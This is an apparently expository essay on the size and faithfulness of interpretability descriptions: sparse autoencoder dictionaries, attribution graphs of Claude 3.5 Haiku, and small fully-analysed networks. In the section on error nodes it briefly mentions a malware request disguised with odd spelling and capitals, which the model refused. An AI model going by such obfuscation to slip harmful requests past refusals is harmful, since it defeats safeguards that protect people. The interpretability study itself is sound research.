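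A related fault is feature absorption, in which a specific feature takes over cases that belong to a general one. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a feature that amounts to "U.S. cities except for New York and Los Angeles", because those two cities have features of their own. The meaning of that entry depends on which other entries the dictionary contains. If Chicago got its own feature in a larger dictionary, the entry for U.S. cities might change too, so adding features to an old list may invalidate its existing entries.

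Ameisen and colleagues think the solution is a hierarchy in which general and specific features exist side by side. One proposal is the Matryoshka autoencoder, which must reconstruct the activations from its first few features alone, then from progressively longer lists, so the early features have to stay general. McDougall and colleagues used this method for Gemma Scope 2, but they still list feature splitting as an open problem and ask whether the method resolves it. If it does, the number of features would depend on which level of the hierarchy is counted.

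### Features that form a curve

When we describe features as splitting, we assume that there are separate concepts to divide or combine, but some concepts may form a continuous family. Compass directions, for example, could lie on a circle in the model's activations, with each point representing a slightly different direction. It is unclear how many features such a circle should count as.

In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained small autoencoders on points from a circle, which is a simple manifold (a curve, surface or similar shape in any number of dimensions). The circle lies in a plane, so a few features are enough to reconstruct it. Yet the autoencoders kept reducing their loss by covering the circle with more features, each active on a shorter arc. It could take dozens of features before adding more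 stopped reducing the loss.

If a common family can absorb so many entries, a growing dictionary may spend its capacity there instead of on rare concepts. Michaud and colleagues treat this as a problem of allocation. Let $p_i$ be how often family $i$ occurs, $n_i$ the number of entries the dictionary gives it, and $L_i(n_i)$ the loss that remains on it. Training then has to minimise

$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i) \quad\text{with}\quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

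If every concept is a single direction, one entry per concept removes all the loss that can be removed. The best use of $N$ entries is therefore to give one to each of the $N$ most common concepts, which agrees with the frequency rule from the Sonnet study.

Now suppose that every family is a manifold whose loss falls gradually, as $n_i^{-\beta}$, and that frequencies fall as $p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. At the best allocation, one more entry must bring the same gain wherever it goes. Setting those gains equal gives

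$$n_i \propto p_i^{1/(1+\beta)} \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of families with at least one entry grows in proportion to $N$. If $\beta$ is smaller, extra entries go mostly to the common families, and the number of families discovered grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, a dictionary ten times as large finds only about five times as many families. Even a single manifold can greatly reduce the number discovered. In one simulation where the most common family was a manifold and all the others were ordinary features, a dictionary of 100 million entries found only 3 million features.

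Real dictionaries may not behave this way. Michaud and colleagues measured values of $\beta$ near 0.05, but on hollow spheres, where every point is the same distance from the centre. Real features vary in strength, so the points should lie at different distances. When the researchers added that variation, the autoencoders stopped using additional entries after about two per dimension, or four for a circle. They call this probably the strongest argument against the problem.

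They also looked for crowding in Gemma Scope. If many entries shared one curve, their directions should be nearly identical to their neighbours', but few were. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 entries with a very close neighbour, and in the one dictionary they examined, those neighbours were all dead.

The value of $\alpha$ is even less certain. Michaud and colleagues estimate 0.5 to 0.7 from how quickly feature frequencies fall off in two Gemma Scope dictionaries. But their formula sets the slope equal to $-(1+\alpha)$, so the slopes they measured, between −0.57 and −0.74, would make $\alpha$ negative. They leave open whether real dictionaries have the problem, so a list of 100 million entries might represent nearly 100 million concepts or far fewer.

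### Different runs, different lists

The list of features in a dictionary also changes when its size stays the same. Training starts from random numbers, and different random numbers lead to a different dictionary. The 2025 paper *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* reports this finding.

Suppose two runs each yield a dictionary of 100,000 features, and half the features in each have a match in the other. Together they contain 150,000 distinct features. If both were random samples from one true list, that list would have 100,000 × 100,000 / 50,000 = 200,000 entries, by the method ecologists use to estimate a fish population from two catches. But dictionaries favour common concepts, which would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low. And if the unmatched features are just different ways of dividing up the same concepts, the layer has no single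 correct, or canonical, list of features to sample from.

For one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, He and colleagues compared two dictionaries of the same size, one trained with a penalty on activity and the other by keeping only the most active features. They matched each feature to its nearest counterpart in the other dictionary, and the matches were much closer than those between two random dictionaries. The two training methods thus recovered much of the same geometry, though not the same list of features. McDougall and colleagues have released versions of some dictionaries that differ only in their random numbers, so others can measure the effect of randomness alone.

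How well people or machines can interpret the entries may not be a strict enough test for choosing between two lists, given the finding in the title of *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). An entry could score well because it reflects patterns in the text, yet reveal little about what the model learned.

### Does more data bring the count to an end?

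The more recent *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) examines how many different activation vectors an autoencoder has to see, though its result might seem to show that dictionaries reach a limit. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov trained dictionaries of four sizes for one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, keeping the total number of training examples fixed while changing how many were unique. At one extreme every example was new, and at the other the autoencoder went through the same small set 128 times.

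More variety helped at first, then made almost no difference. The table gives the results for the longest training runs, which used 1.28 billion examples. Koriagin and colleagues count a dictionary as saturated when its explained variance is within 0.005 of the best they observed for dictionaries of that size.

| Features in the dictionary | Best explained variance | Unique activations needed to saturate |
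|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 0.653 | 20–40 million |
| 32,000 | 0.681 | 40–80 million |
| 64,000 | 0.703 | 80–160 million |
| 128,000 | 0.720 | 160–320 million |

Each row has its own plateau. Doubling the dictionary raised the explained variance by two or three percentage points and doubled the number of unique activations it could use, so each plateau reflects the limit of a dictionary of that size. The result is useful for storage, which it cut by a factor of 8 to 64, but it doesn't show that there are no more features to find in the layer. Koriagin and colleagues note that the effective amount of data in their formula does not measure the number of features.

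They also fitted a curve to estimate the explained variance with unlimited data and an unlimited dictionary. With 32 features active on an average token, it levels off at 0.760. For GPT-4, also with 32 active features, the formula from Gao and colleagues implies a ceiling of about 0.80. The two estimates come from different models and ways of scaling the activations, but both leave roughly a fifth to a quarter of the variance unexplained.

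This ceiling depends on the method as well as the model. Koriagin and colleagues trained another type of autoencoder on the same layer, with only 32,000 features but about 100 active per token. It explained 0.763 of the variance, slightly above the supposed limit. Using more active features per token may therefore lower the error without requiring a larger dictionary. However, other researchers have found that a badly chosen number of active features can mix separate features together.

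Explained variance is also a poor measure of how well a dictionary captures the rare concepts that make up most of a long list, because they occur so seldom that losing them barely changes an average over all tokens. For the largest dictionary, Koriagin and colleagues recommend storing 160 million unique activations. If examples were independent, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would have about an 85% chance of never occurring in that set. Repeating the set could not teach the autoencoder that concept, and the explained-variance curve would look just as flat.

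## Attribution graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku and the hours they take

Explaining a single answer doesn't require a complete list of features, because only a few hundred are active on any one token. Two papers Anthropic published in March 2025 rely on this. Ameisen and colleagues describe how to build attribution graphs, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses them to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then the company's lightweight commercial model. The papers report how large the graphs are and roughly how long a person takes to read one.

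### Building a graph

The researchers first replace the model's MLP blocks with a cross-layer transcoder. Each transcoder feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps approximate the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The transcoder is trained much like a sparse autoencoder, with a penalty on feature activity. Because the features stand in for the blocks' neurons, the researchers can connect them directly to one another.

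Ameisen and colleagues call the result a replacement model. It runs on its own, but not very accurately, and its errors build up from layer to layer. On selected passages where their 18-layer research model predicted the right token with less than 80% confidence, the best replacement model's top prediction matched the original's half the time.

The researchers therefore correct the replacement model for each prompt they study. They add the difference between each real MLP output and its imitation, which appears in the graph as an error node. They also freeze the attention patterns, and the factors that rescale the vectors inside each layer, at their values from the original model's run. The corrected model gives exactly the original output, but only on that prompt. The error terms are specific to one input, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains.

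With these quantities frozen, the effect of one feature on another is a product of two numbers:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activity of the source feature $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of its connection to the target feature $t$ on this prompt. The connection strength is a sum over every route from the directions that $s$ writes to the direction that $t$ reads. Some routes run straight along the residual stream, and others pass through attention heads, the parallel units of an attention block. A feature's incoming edges add up to its total input. Suppose a "Dallas" feature has an activity of 5 and connects to a "Texas" feature with a strength of 0.4. The edge between them is then 5 × 0.4 = 2, and if the Texas feature's total input is 8, the Dallas feature supplied a quarter of it.

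Finally, the researchers prune the graph. They calculate each node's influence on the output along all direct and indirect paths. By default, they keep the most influential nodes, which together account for about 80% of the total influence, and then the edges among those nodes that carry about 98% of the remaining influence. They chose these thresholds by hand and call them arbitrary.

### Dallas, Texas, Austin

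Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence or worked out the state first and then the capital. Lindsey and colleagues built the attribution graph for "Austin" and grouped its features by hand into supernodes.

One path in the diagram runs from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin". Another starts at the word "capital" and passes through "say a capital" before it joins the first at "say Austin". The "Texas" and "Dallas" features also raise the probability of "Austin" directly, which suggests that the model combines two-step reasoning with a memorised association.

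The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested the graph's predictions on the real model. When they suppressed the "Dallas" features, the "Texas" features weakened while "say a capital" hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model gave answers that were not capitals. They then replaced the "Texas" features with the "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

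This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because the swap changed the answer as the diagram predicts. But the swap doesn't show that the diagram is complete. For example, one of the features in the "Texas" group responds to law and government in Texas, which is irrelevant here but could matter on another prompt. The graph also contained a feature that makes "Austin" less likely just when it is the expected next word. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence, but do not know exactly what the features do.

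### How large the graphs are

The researchers trained transcoders of several sizes for both models. The largest had these properties:

| | 18-layer research model | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Features, all layers together | 10 million | 30 million |
| Average number active per token | 88 | 235 |
| Reconstruction error | about 11.5% | 21.7% |
| Training tokens | about 3 billion | about 16 billion |

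An unpruned graph can have millions of edges because so many features are active at once. At 235 active features per token, a 20-token prompt has about 4,700, which form 22 million ordered pairs. Influence runs only from earlier layers to later ones, and never from a later token to an earlier one. Each of these rules excludes about half the pairs, leaving about 5.5 million possible edges. A 40-token prompt would have four times as many.

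Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and edges by a factor of 500. Applying those factors to the graph for the 20-token prompt leaves about 470 nodes and 11,000 edges. The published figures for a typical pruned graph are similar, at hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

These graphs would be even larger with an ordinary transcoder, which has separate features for each layer's MLP block. The 18-layer model completes the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with "Denmark". On this prompt, an ordinary transcoder produced a chain of seven "Copenhagen" features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder merged them into features in the first layer. The average path from prompt to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3.

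Some of that saving may come from leaving out things the model does. In the larger graph, "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features reinforce each other across several layers, but the smaller graph shows no such reinforcement. If the model does work this way, the shorter description is less accurate, a risk Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge.

### What pruning removes

The four pruned graphs from the first section, all for the same acronym prompt, show what is lost with each cut. Completeness is again the share of the input to important nodes that comes from nodes still in the graph.

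| Influence kept when choosing nodes | Nodes | Completeness | Lost since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 | |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 | 99 nodes, 0.04 of completeness |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 | 82 nodes, 0.13 of completeness |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 | 28 nodes, 0.12 of completeness |

The largest of the four graphs leaves 0.13 of the input to its important nodes unexplained. The first cut removes 99 nodes, more than a third of the graph, and lowers completeness by 0.04. The second removes fewer nodes but lowers completeness by three times as much. The last cut lowers completeness by about ten times as much per node as the first, and leaves more than two-fifths of that input unexplained.

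Completeness is also a lenient measure because it gives partial credit. Ameisen and colleagues also use a stricter one, the replacement score, which counts only influence that travels from the prompt to the output without passing through an error node. For a short prompt about patent examiners, a graph with a completeness of 0.80 had a replacement score of 0.61. With an ordinary transcoder, completeness fell only to 0.78, but the replacement score fell to 0.37. A graph can therefore explain most of the input to each node but fail to trace most chains of influence all the way from prompt to output.

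Newer transcoders raise these scores a little, sometimes by making the graph bigger. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) compares four designs on the same 100 prompts. The best one had 360 active features per token and scored 0.04 higher on replacement and 0.008 higher on completeness than another design with the same number. The design that came second on replacement reconstructed the MLP outputs least accurately, but it had 452 active features per token. Having a quarter more nodes allows over 50% more edges, which gave influence more paths to follow.

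Readers usually see diagrams that are smaller than any of these pruned graphs. The one for Dallas, for example, has a handful of supernodes. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately gave such diagrams no score, because the diagrams leave out parts that are necessary but dull, such as features for "this is a math problem". An earlier study that built circuits from autoencoder features gives a rough idea of the loss. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), the circuits interpreted in that study had a faithfulness of only 0.21, on a scale where 1 means the circuit alone performs the task as well as the whole model and 0 means it does no better than a model with all the autoencoder features removed.

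### Hours per graph

Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained reader can spot the key mechanisms in a graph in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within 1–2 hours. Validation experiments can take more time. When Anthropic announced the papers, it said that understanding a circuit takes a few hours of human effort, even when the prompt has only tens of words.

These numbers are the researchers' impressions. They did not time anyone, and they do not say how many graphs or readers they had in mind. The readers were the people who had built the method and its viewing software, which they say takes some time to learn. Neuronpedia reports that researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have collaborated on replicating and extending the method, so a timed study with other readers should be possible by now.

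The 1–2 hours also apply only when the method works. Lindsey and colleagues say it gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they find this hard to quantify. If the failures took as long as the successes, each satisfying explanation would take 4–8 hours. The figure may be lower, because a reader could give up early on an unpromising graph.

It can be hard to tell why a graph fails. In about half of the rhyming couplets the researchers examined, features for the final word of a line were active before Haiku began writing the line. In the rest, Haiku may not have planned ahead, or the dictionary may lack features for the planned words.

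At an assumed one minute per node and ten seconds per edge, reading all of the 470 nodes and 11,000 edges calculated above would take close to 40 hours. The researchers report taking 1–2 hours to get the overall picture, because they follow the strongest paths and ignore most of the rest. Lindsey and colleagues call the complexity behind even simple responses their most consistent finding. They think that only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe the model's mechanisms faithfully.

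### Why attention goes where it does

Some of the model's computation is missing from the graph even before pruning. The largest gap comes from freezing attention. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph has an edge from the first "Sally" to the answer, so the model evidently copied the name. But the graph doesn't show how the model found the right word to copy, which is the interesting question. The researchers found many prompts for which this gap made their graphs essentially useless.

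In July 2025 Kamath and colleagues published a way to fill it. An attention head gives each earlier position a score, and higher scores attract more attention. The score depends on the residual stream at two positions, the one that is looking ($q$, for query) and the one it might look at ($k$, for key). If a dictionary splits both vectors into features, the score splits into pairs:

$$\text{score}(q,k) = \sum_i \sum_j f_i(q)\, f_j(k)\; d_i^{\top} W d_j \;+\; \text{terms with bias or error}$$

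As before, $f_i$ is a feature's strength and $d_i$ its direction. The head's matrix $W$ determines which pairs of directions attract attention. Part of the explanation for "Aunt Sally" is that features for the names of aunts and uncles were active at both positions. When the researchers suppressed these features at the first "Sally", only in the attention computation, the model stopped copying and suggested common names for aunts instead. They had to do this in about 3–10% of the model's heads to get the effect.

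The formula has one term for each pair of features, so its size grows with the square of the number of active features. With 200 features active at each position, one head has 40,000 feature pairs for each pair of positions. A 20-token prompt has 210 pairs of positions, counting each position with itself, so a full account of one head would have 8.4 million terms, more than the 5.5 million possible edges in the whole unpruned graph. In practice, Kamath and colleagues look only at heads that carry an important edge, and list the largest terms first.

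The team also had to identify which heads carry each edge. In the original graphs, an edge can skip many layers, and information may pass through a different head at each one. With ten heads per layer, plus the option of bypassing them all, there are $11^5$, or about 161,000, possible routes through five layers. The team avoided this by training an autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. Each path along an edge now passes through at most one head, though several heads can contribute to the edge in parallel. But the new graphs lack the shortcuts of the cross-layer transcoder, so a concept that persists through ten layers may need a node in each. Edges through the MLP blocks are also no longer linear, which may make them more specific to the prompt.

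Kamath and colleagues do not give an overall size for the combined graphs. Their method explains a head's score for each position separately, but positions compete for attention. To understand why the model attended to "Sally", a reader may also need to know why it did not attend to other positions.

Another way to keep the graph small is to change the model. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, trained two models further with a penalty on every link between tokens. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, kept 0.22% of its attention links, and the 7-billion-parameter OLMo kept 0.44%. The models' prediction error rose slightly, from 3.48 to about 3.50 for GPT-2 and from 2.25 to about 2.29 for OLMo. Circuits for particular tasks then needed up to four times fewer heads and up to a hundred times fewer edges.

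These reductions suggest that much of the complexity in attention is unnecessary for the model's performance. But the smaller circuits describe the retrained models, so a complete description of the original would still have to include the links that the penalty removed.

### Features that matter by being silent

An attribution graph contains only active features, but sometimes a feature matters because it is inactive. Haiku has "can't answer" features that are active by default when someone asks a question. If the question is about a well-known person such as Michael Jordan, features for familiar names suppress them and the model answers. If it is about Michael Batkin, an invented person, they stay active and the model says it doesn't know. The suppressed features are an important part of explaining why the model answers the question about Jordan, but they don't appear in the graph for that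 question.

The dictionary has 30 million features, so a graph that included every inactive feature would need 600 million nodes for a 20-token prompt. Only about 235 features are active on a token, which means inactive features outnumber active ones by more than 100,000 to one.

The researchers instead compared pairs of prompts, such as one about Jordan and one about Batkin, and looked at features active on at least one of them. If the two prompts are of similar length, this at most doubles the number of nodes and roughly quadruples the number of possible edges. But someone has to guess which comparison will reveal the missing feature. Ameisen and colleagues would like a method that doesn't involve guessing, and suggest looking for features that become active when one other feature is removed.

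### Errors that the graph cannot trace

Error nodes affect other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so a reader cannot trace an effect back past one. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, someone asks Haiku to write malware and disguises the request with odd spelling and capital letters. Haiku refuses, but almost all the nodes on the disguised words are error nodes, so a reader cannot see what triggered the refusal. Kamath and colleagues had a similar problem with a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War. They showed that the model attends to the option marked by "correct answer" features, but error nodes hid part of how those features became active on "1945".

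Replacing error nodes with features requires a better dictionary, which might have a great many more features but leave the graph for each prompt about the same size. As the Haiku dictionaries grew, their reconstruction error fell. The number of features active per token also fell, partly because the researchers penalized activity more heavily in the larger dictionaries.

A graph without error nodes could still be wrong, since a transcoder might reproduce the right outputs by different steps. To check for this, Ameisen and colleagues removed features one at a time from the 18-layer model on 20 prompts. The effects on later features had a correlation of 0.72 with those the graphs predicted. They also disturbed both the original model and its replacement. The results agreed fairly well one layer later, but the discrepancies grew with each further layer.

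### Graphs made of plain neurons

All these graphs depend on a trained dictionary, so they inherit its errors and split features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked whether the model's own neurons could be used instead. They worked mostly with Llama 3.1 8B. To find the neurons that matter, they estimated each one's effect on the output, again with attention frozen.

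On a test of subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" after "The parents", about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly. Circuits built from autoencoder features needed about as many nodes. Starting from the 1,000 most important neurons, however, the researchers needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness above 80%.

They also repeated the Dallas example. Their method picked out 257 neurons, from which they chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups that closely matched the supernodes from Haiku, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Strengthening or suppressing a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six. The results were strikingly similar to Haiku's, even though the model and the units used to describe it were different. But a graph with 257 nodes is no smaller than a typical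 pruned graph from a transcoder, and the researchers say that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The same team's follow-up, *ADAG* (2026), automates the grouping and describing.

Using neurons as the units of description makes the dictionary smaller. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, about 459,000 in total, and that number doesn't grow with more training or a larger budget. Using neurons also avoids reconstruction error.

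Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons much worse than transcoders. Arora and colleagues object that this comparison kept the most active neurons rather than those with the greatest effect on the output. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found evidence that partly supported both sides. They kept only the most active neurons and added a small trained correction. The resulting model's text predictions were closer to the original's than those of a model built on transcoders, even though it reproduced the MLP outputs less accurately. In attribution graphs, however, neurons had lower replacement scores than the transcoders from Gemma Scope. A neuron's strongest activations were about as easy to interpret as a feature's, but its weaker ones often mixed several meanings, so a list of neurons would be short but many of its entries would need several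 descriptions.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also noticed that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons. In the last third of the layers, such copies made up at least 40% of the nodes in attribution graphs for all but one of the transcoders they tested. These copies were also the most likely features to reappear when training started from different random numbers. For one layer of Gemma 3 4B, about 9,800 of the 32,000 features in a dictionary had a close match in a second run. In a dictionary of a million features, about 32 times larger, only 22,000 did.

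A list of only the repeatable features might have tens of thousands of entries per layer instead of millions, but it could leave out real concepts. When the researchers looked for 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature fired most strongly on the right phrase in about three-quarters of cases, while individual neurons almost never did.

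## Tasks and small networks that have been described in full

An attribution graph covers a single predicted token, but some descriptions cover every input of a given kind. Researchers have written them for a few narrow tasks, such as adding two numbers, and for a few networks small enough to study in full. For these, we can compare the description's length with the number of inputs it covers and with the size of the network.

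### Ten thousand sums

Ameisen and colleagues studied how their models complete prompts like "calc: 36+59=", where both numbers run from 0 to 99. There are only 10,000 such prompts, so the researchers could check a feature on all of them. For each feature, they drew a grid with one cell for every pair of numbers. The grid describes the feature completely within this task. A diagonal stripe means the feature responds to a certain total, and a regular lattice means it responds to final digits.

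Some features respond to one of the two numbers, for example any number ending in 9 or near 30. Others respond to a total that ends in 5 or is close to 92. What the researchers call lookup-table features come between these two groups and respond to a combination, such as one number ending in 6 and the other in 9. For 36+59, Claude 3.5 Haiku computed the last digit along one path and the rough size of the answer along two others, and the results combined to give 95.

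The lookup-table features are there because a feature can't recognise a total in one step. Let $g(x)$ and $h(y)$ be what the first and second numbers contribute to a feature's input, and suppose the feature fires when their sum is positive. Then

$$\big(g(1)+h(4)\big)+\big(g(2)+h(3)\big)=\big(g(1)+h(3)\big)+\big(g(2)+h(4)\big)$$

Suppose a feature for "the total is 5" adds one contribution from each input number and fires when the result is positive. It must fire on 1+4 and 2+3, so the contributions from these four numbers add up to a positive value. The sums 1+3 and 2+4 use the same four contributions, so the feature also fires on at least one of them, even though neither totals 5. The model therefore needs an intermediate step, and the description needs entries for it.

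The researchers tested the diagram by suppressing features in Haiku. Without the features for a final 6, the model answered 98, as if it had kept the tens digit and taken the ones digit from 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a final 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against taking such numerical explanations too seriously.

In the 18-layer model, 2,931 features are prominent on this task, or about one for every 3.4 prompts. Their grids have 29 million cells in total, while a table of the answers has 10,000 entries and the method taught in school fits on a page. Describing how this model adds therefore takes far more space than describing addition. Many of the features are probably used for other tasks too, so in a description of the whole model, only part of the space they take up should be attributed to addition.

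Most of the global weights between these features made sense. For example, features for saying a number that ends in 5 receive input from the "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" features. The map extends the diagram from one sum to all sums, but it includes only connections that run directly along the residual stream.

Even here, the researchers made many mistakes when they labelled features from examples of text alone. They mistook a "6 + 9" feature for one that detects totals ending in 5. They also had trouble distinguishing features that respond to rough sizes on different scales, and telling whether a feature responds only to certain numbers or those numbers are just common in the text. The grids exposed these errors, but nobody can draw a grid of every request a model might refuse. Labels in a general dictionary probably contain similar mistakes, and correcting them would make many entries longer.

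### Global weights outside arithmetic

Outside such a narrow task, the map is much harder to read. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature for saying the name of a game, many had no clear relation to games. Their correction for co-activity multiplies each raw weight $V_{ij}$, from feature $i$ to feature $j$, by a measure of how active the two are together:

$$V'_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\, V_{ij}$$

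Here $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the features' activities, averaged over a large sample of text. With this correction, far more of the game feature's top connections made sense. But the correction handles inhibition badly. If one feature always silences another, the two are never active together, so the correction sets their connection to zero and removes a link that may be essential.

Connections that pass through attention are missing because their strength changes with the prompt. Researchers could calculate a separate set of weights for every head, but they would still have to explain which tokens each head attends to. Attention probably varies little between addition prompts because they all have the same form, but ordinary text is not so uniform.

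### A network that adds by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied small transformers trained only on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a twelve-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. They report that they "fully reverse engineer" the algorithm the networks learned, which turns each number into an angle and adds the angles.

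On a dial with $n$ numbers, let $w = 2\pi k/n$ for some whole number $k$. The network can represent $a$ by $\cos wa$ and $\sin wa$, and combine two numbers through a school identity:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$

It can then score each candidate answer $c$ by $\cos w(a+b-c)$, which reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer. On the twelve-hour dial with $k=1$, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. These angles add up to 420°, which is the same as 60°, the position of 2.

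With 100 numbers on one dial, the neighbours of the right answer score 0.998, so the right answer wins by a tiny margin. Several dials with different values of $k$ separate the candidates better, and only a few are needed. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that a range of networks share one abstract algorithm, and that the number of features it uses grows only with the logarithm of $n$. If $n$ rises from 100 to a million, the table of answers grows from 10,000 entries to a trillion, while the number of features roughly triples.

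Nanda and colleagues did not describe their network in full. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that they did not explain how the MLP block produces scores of the required form. A later study of related networks described the block by running it on every input, which yields a description as long as a full table of its inputs and outputs. Nanda and colleagues' account of the algorithm was therefore short partly because it left out a component.

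These networks also show that the number of weights doesn't determine the length of a description. The networks first memorise examples and later learn the general method. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes how the general circuit forms gradually while performance on new sums stays poor, and how training then removes the memorised parts. One explanation is that the general circuit is more efficient under weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Describing the same network would take something like a table early in training and a formula at the end.

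### Measuring an explanation by the length of a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found a way to measure the size of an explanation. They trained 151 small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model has one attention head, no MLP block and 8,320 weights, a figure calculated from its dimensions. The models were right on 99.92% of inputs on average.

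The researchers then proved lower bounds on each model's accuracy. Each proof consists of a written argument and a computation on the model's weights. The computation is much longer than any reasonable argument, so they measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in it. The simplest proof is to run the model on all 64⁴, or 16.8 million, inputs, which gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the model works. A good explanation should allow a much shorter proof with nearly as strong a guarantee.

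In these models, the attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, almost regardless of which number comes last. It then copies what it attends to, so the model usually outputs the largest number.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ (141 trillion) | 99.9% | 2³⁰ (1.1 billion) |
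| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.3% | 2¹⁴ (16,384) |
| Also treat all sufficiently small numbers alike | 2²¹ (2.1 million) | 70.2% | 2¹³ (8,192) |

The second proof relies on a head averaging what it copies. A mixture of smaller numbers can't push the model further toward a wrong answer than the worst of them alone, so it's enough to check the largest number, the last number and one other. The proof also treats where the head attends separately from what it copies, which lets it reuse intermediate results. Together, these steps make the proof about four million times shorter and lower the guarantee by less than five percentage points.

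The third proof saves only another factor of 16, and the guarantee falls by 25 percentage points. It groups together the numbers that are well below the maximum and assumes that the model always receives the most harmful of them. It also depends on a careful way of bounding sums, without which the guarantee drops to 35%.

The last column counts the numbers still needed to determine the model's behaviour if the explanation is right about its structure. For the first proof, these are all the output scores on every input. The explanation "look at the largest number and copy it" takes one sentence, but even the shortest proofs that turn it into a guarantee leave about 4,000 to 8,000 numbers to supply, roughly half to all of the model's weight count.

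Much of what remains is noise. Attention in these models depends on a product of four matrices, and the main component of that product is about 620 times as strong as the next. When the researchers simplified each matrix separately, they saw no pattern in the small remainders. A proof must allow for these remainders combining in the worst possible way. For example, 100 errors of size 1 with random signs typically add up to about 10, but without information about the signs, a proof must allow for 100. In the real models, the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee useless.

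Multiplying the matrices out avoids the problem but lengthens the proof. Gross and colleagues speculate that there is often no short explanation of why noise doesn't build up through a network. They suggest aiming for statements about typical cases instead. A description that is usually right could be far shorter than one with a guaranteed limit on its error.

### Training models to have short descriptions

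Another way to shorten a description is to train a simpler model. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which discourages the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

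The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as choosing whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its error below a fixed level. The remaining circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models with the same overall prediction loss.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges, where an edge is a single nonzero weight. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another records its type, and an attention head copies the type to the end of the string. The four main components have 41 edges in all, so this task uses less than a quarter of their connections. A complete description would have to explain the rest. In a circuit that counts nested brackets, six channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and components that the researchers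 left out of their explanation add another 1,217.

The bracket circuit did lead to a successful prediction. The circuit averages over the text so far, so a very long list should dilute the signal and make the model close a nested list with too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar capability.

Gao and colleagues spent about one researcher-day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. At nine edges a day, describing a model with ten million nonzero weights would take over a million working days. Researchers would probably work faster once they knew the common components, but the remaining circuits are likely to be harder.

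These models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers struggled to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, and think the approach is unlikely ever to produce a frontier model. They tried linking a sparse model to an ordinary one, so that changes in the first carry over to the second. This worked on two simple tasks, though less strongly on one.

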